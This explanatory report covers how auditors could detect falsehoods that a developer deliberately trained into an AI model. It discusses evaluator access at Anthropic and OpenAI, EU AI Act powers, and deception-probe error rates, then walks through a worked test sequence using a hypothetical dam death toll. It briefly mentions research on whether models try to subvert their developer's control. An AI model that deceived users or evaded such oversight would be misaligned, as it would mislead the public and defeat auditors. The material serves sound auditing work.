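Anthropic now gives some evaluators much more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and can use internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

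Anthropic says it can't publish training information and instead offers evaluators access to its internal information. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that embedded evaluators can watch models in training, follow the decisions behind them and speak to employees. This access could well include training data and base models, but the descriptions are too general to guarantee either.

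Redaction has already limited what the public can learn. METR could share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was free to disclose this, describe the important omissions and disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

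Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers. A dialogue with a false death toll would hardly help another developer, so an evaluator who found one would have a good case for publishing it.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, do cover training data and, depending on the assessment, checkpoints, source code and conversations with staff. The checkpoints could include a base model, but the terms do not guarantee access to one.

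Apollo's pilot comes closest to what an audit for trained falsehoods would need. Its six staff will spend four months at OpenAI, with access to selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions in training. They will study whether models try to subvert their developer's control, not whether the developer misleads users. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts. Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

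Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts, and says this is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI, but it can report which of its requests for further access OpenAI refused. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

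Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This matters especially for evidence of intention. If an engineer said that a manager had ordered the figure 12, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a document to publish the claim. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal.

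The evidence may also change before anyone else can check it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for a security flaw, but a company could also use the time to replace the model with one that no longer gives the false answer. Auditors should therefore save the model's replies and hash before they report anything to the company.

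An auditor who can't see a record can ask for a written assurance instead. In a 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions its assessment depended on. A developer willing to deceive the public might also deceive an auditor, but after a specific written denial it would have a harder time calling the falsehood a misunderstanding.

### What the European Commission can demand

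The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that private auditors lack. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. The documentation must cover where the training data came from, how the provider selected and filtered them, what the model is designed to optimise for, and the reasons for key design choices. Evidence that a developer intended a falsehood is likely to turn up in records on these subjects.

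Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can do this to assess compliance when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate risks on the scale of the whole EU market. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine providers that refuse access or supply misleading information, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

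These powers exist to enforce the Act, which contains no general ban on training a model to state a falsehood. A wrong death toll for one dam would probably not justify an evaluation on its own, though a gap in the documentation might justify a request for information. The Act also exempts many open-weight models from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risks. Auditors can test the exempt models most thoroughly but may have the fewest records to compare with the results.

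### Why most flags can be wrong

An auditor who doesn't know which subject to suspect might run a detector over a large collection of false answers. Suppose the collection has 10,000 answers and 200 of them are trained falsehoods, though nobody knows the true proportion for any commercial model.

The table compares two detectors. The first is right 65% of the time on each group, which is about how well the did-you-lie probe does on trained lies. The second matches the corrected figure for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe.

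| Detector | Trained falsehoods flagged | Honest errors flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 65% of the time on each group | 130 | 3,430 | 4% |
| Catches 73.2%, with 1% false positives | 146 | 98 | 60% |
| Catches 73.2%, with 10% false positives | 146 | 980 | 13% |

The same results follow from a rule for updating odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of trained falsehoods flagged ÷ share of honest errors flagged)

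The odds start at 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. A flag from the second detector multiplies them by 73.2, which gives about 1.5 to 1, or a 60% probability. A flag from the first detector multiplies them by only 1.9.

Even the 60% is optimistic, because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured the 1% false-positive rate on harmless everyday replies, not on honest errors. If the probe flagged 10% of honest errors, only 13% of its flags would be correct (last row). The 73.2% is uncertain too, because it comes from lies that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. If half of the 200 trained falsehoods were implanted beliefs that the probe couldn't detect, it would find about 73 of them instead of 146, and most of its flags would be wrong even at the 1% rate.

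A detector can still help an auditor decide where to look. If the second one performed as claimed, it would cut 10,000 answers to 244 and keep nearly three quarters of the trained falsehoods. Grouping the flags by subject would help further. If 80 of the false answers concerned the investor's dams, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about one flag among them. Forty flags would be a strong reason to investigate, though an innocent feature that those answers share could have triggered them all.

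### Tests that fail together

Multiplying the odds again for every test that points the same way is valid only if the tests make their mistakes independently. Suppose two tests each flag 70% of trained falsehoods and 10% of honest errors. A flag from one test raises the probability of a trained falsehood from 2% to 12.5%. If the tests were independent, a flag from the second test would raise it to 50%.

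But suppose that, among the statements the first test flagged, the second test flags 90% of the trained falsehoods and 80% of the honest errors. The second flag then adds almost no new information, because it multiplies the odds by only 90 ÷ 80 and raises the probability to about 14%.

Truth probes, self-judgment and honesty fine-tuning could easily fail on the same models, because all three test whether the model still holds a true answer. They may all wrongly flag a model that happened to learn both the right and wrong figures, and all miss a falsehood that a model was trained to believe. Comparison with a base model has different weaknesses, such as forgetting and badly matched questions. A message from the person who ordered the dialogues is evidence that doesn't depend on the model's activations.

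The safest approach is to measure the tests' overlap by running them all on the same few hundred honest errors and counting how many every test flags. Similarly, if the auditor chose the Velmora dam because its builder owns a stake in the developer, that motive has already raised the starting odds and shouldn't count again as evidence.

### An order of tests for each level of access

Auditors should start with the tests that take little effort and could end the inquiry. The example below follows the Velmora answer through all three levels.

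**With queries only**, the auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Save every reply with the date and the model's name, and use ordinary accounts.
2. Repeat the question. The model answers 12 in 48 replies out of 50 and 340 in the other two, so it is very unlikely to be guessing.
3. Reword and translate the question. The model still answers 12 in English but gives 340 in the language of the valley, which is only weak evidence.
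4. Ask about matched disasters. The model understates the toll at all five of the investor's dams but gets 17 of the 20 others right, including some about which other builders had spread false figures.
5. Ask comparable models from other companies. Most of them answer 340, so the true figure was probably in the suspect model's training text as well.

At this level, the most an auditor can conclude is that the product misstates this builder's disasters in particular, and that neither ignorance nor ordinary copying explains this well. The auditor can't yet tell whether the cause is in the weights or in a filter.

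**With downloadable weights**, the auditor can locate the cause more closely:

1. Run the model without a system prompt or filter. It still answers 12, so the cause is in the weights.
2. Read the probabilities of the possible next words. The figure 340 comes second, well ahead of other numbers.
3. Compare the model with its base model. As in the earlier worked comparison, true answers about the investor's dams fall by 64 points relative to those about matched dams.
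4. Fine-tune two copies on matched topics. The copy trained on the investor's dams gains 40 points more on new questions than the other copy does.
5. Apply a truth probe with a threshold set on honest errors. It marks 340 as true, but this adds little because the probe and the fine-tuning share a weakness.

The auditor can now conclude that post-training changed the answers about this builder's dams and that the model still contains at least some of the true figures. If the last two tests had found nothing, an implanted belief or forgetting would have been more likely. Without a published base model, the auditor could conclude only that the model contains true figures that it doesn't give, which a lie the developer didn't seek would also explain.

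**With access inside the company**, the auditor can look for the people responsible:

1. Compare the hashes of the audited and served weights. They match.
2. Find the checkpoint at which the answer changed. If the company saved 64 and the answer changed only once, testing the middle one and halving the range each time takes about six tests. The model answers 340 at checkpoint 41 and 12 at checkpoint 42.
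3. Examine all the data, rater instructions and reward criteria used between those two checkpoints. They include 600 dialogues that give the toll as 12.
4. Repeat the training from checkpoint 41 without those dialogues. The model keeps answering 340, so the dialogues caused the change.
5. Find out who ordered them. The version history names an employee, whose message to a contractor asks for dialogues that give 12 and never mention the inquiry's figure.

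If the model already answered 12 at its first post-training checkpoint, the auditor would search the pretraining data instead and check how the developer chose the relevant documents.

From the employee's message, the auditor can conclude that someone at the company deliberately had the model trained to give a figure that contradicted the inquiry. To show that the employee knew 12 was false, the auditor would need one more piece of evidence, such as an email accepting the inquiry's findings. If the message had only asked the contractor to use the builder's press release, the employee might have believed the release. The auditor would also need separate evidence that the company's managers approved the order, as with the employee who changed Grok's prompt.
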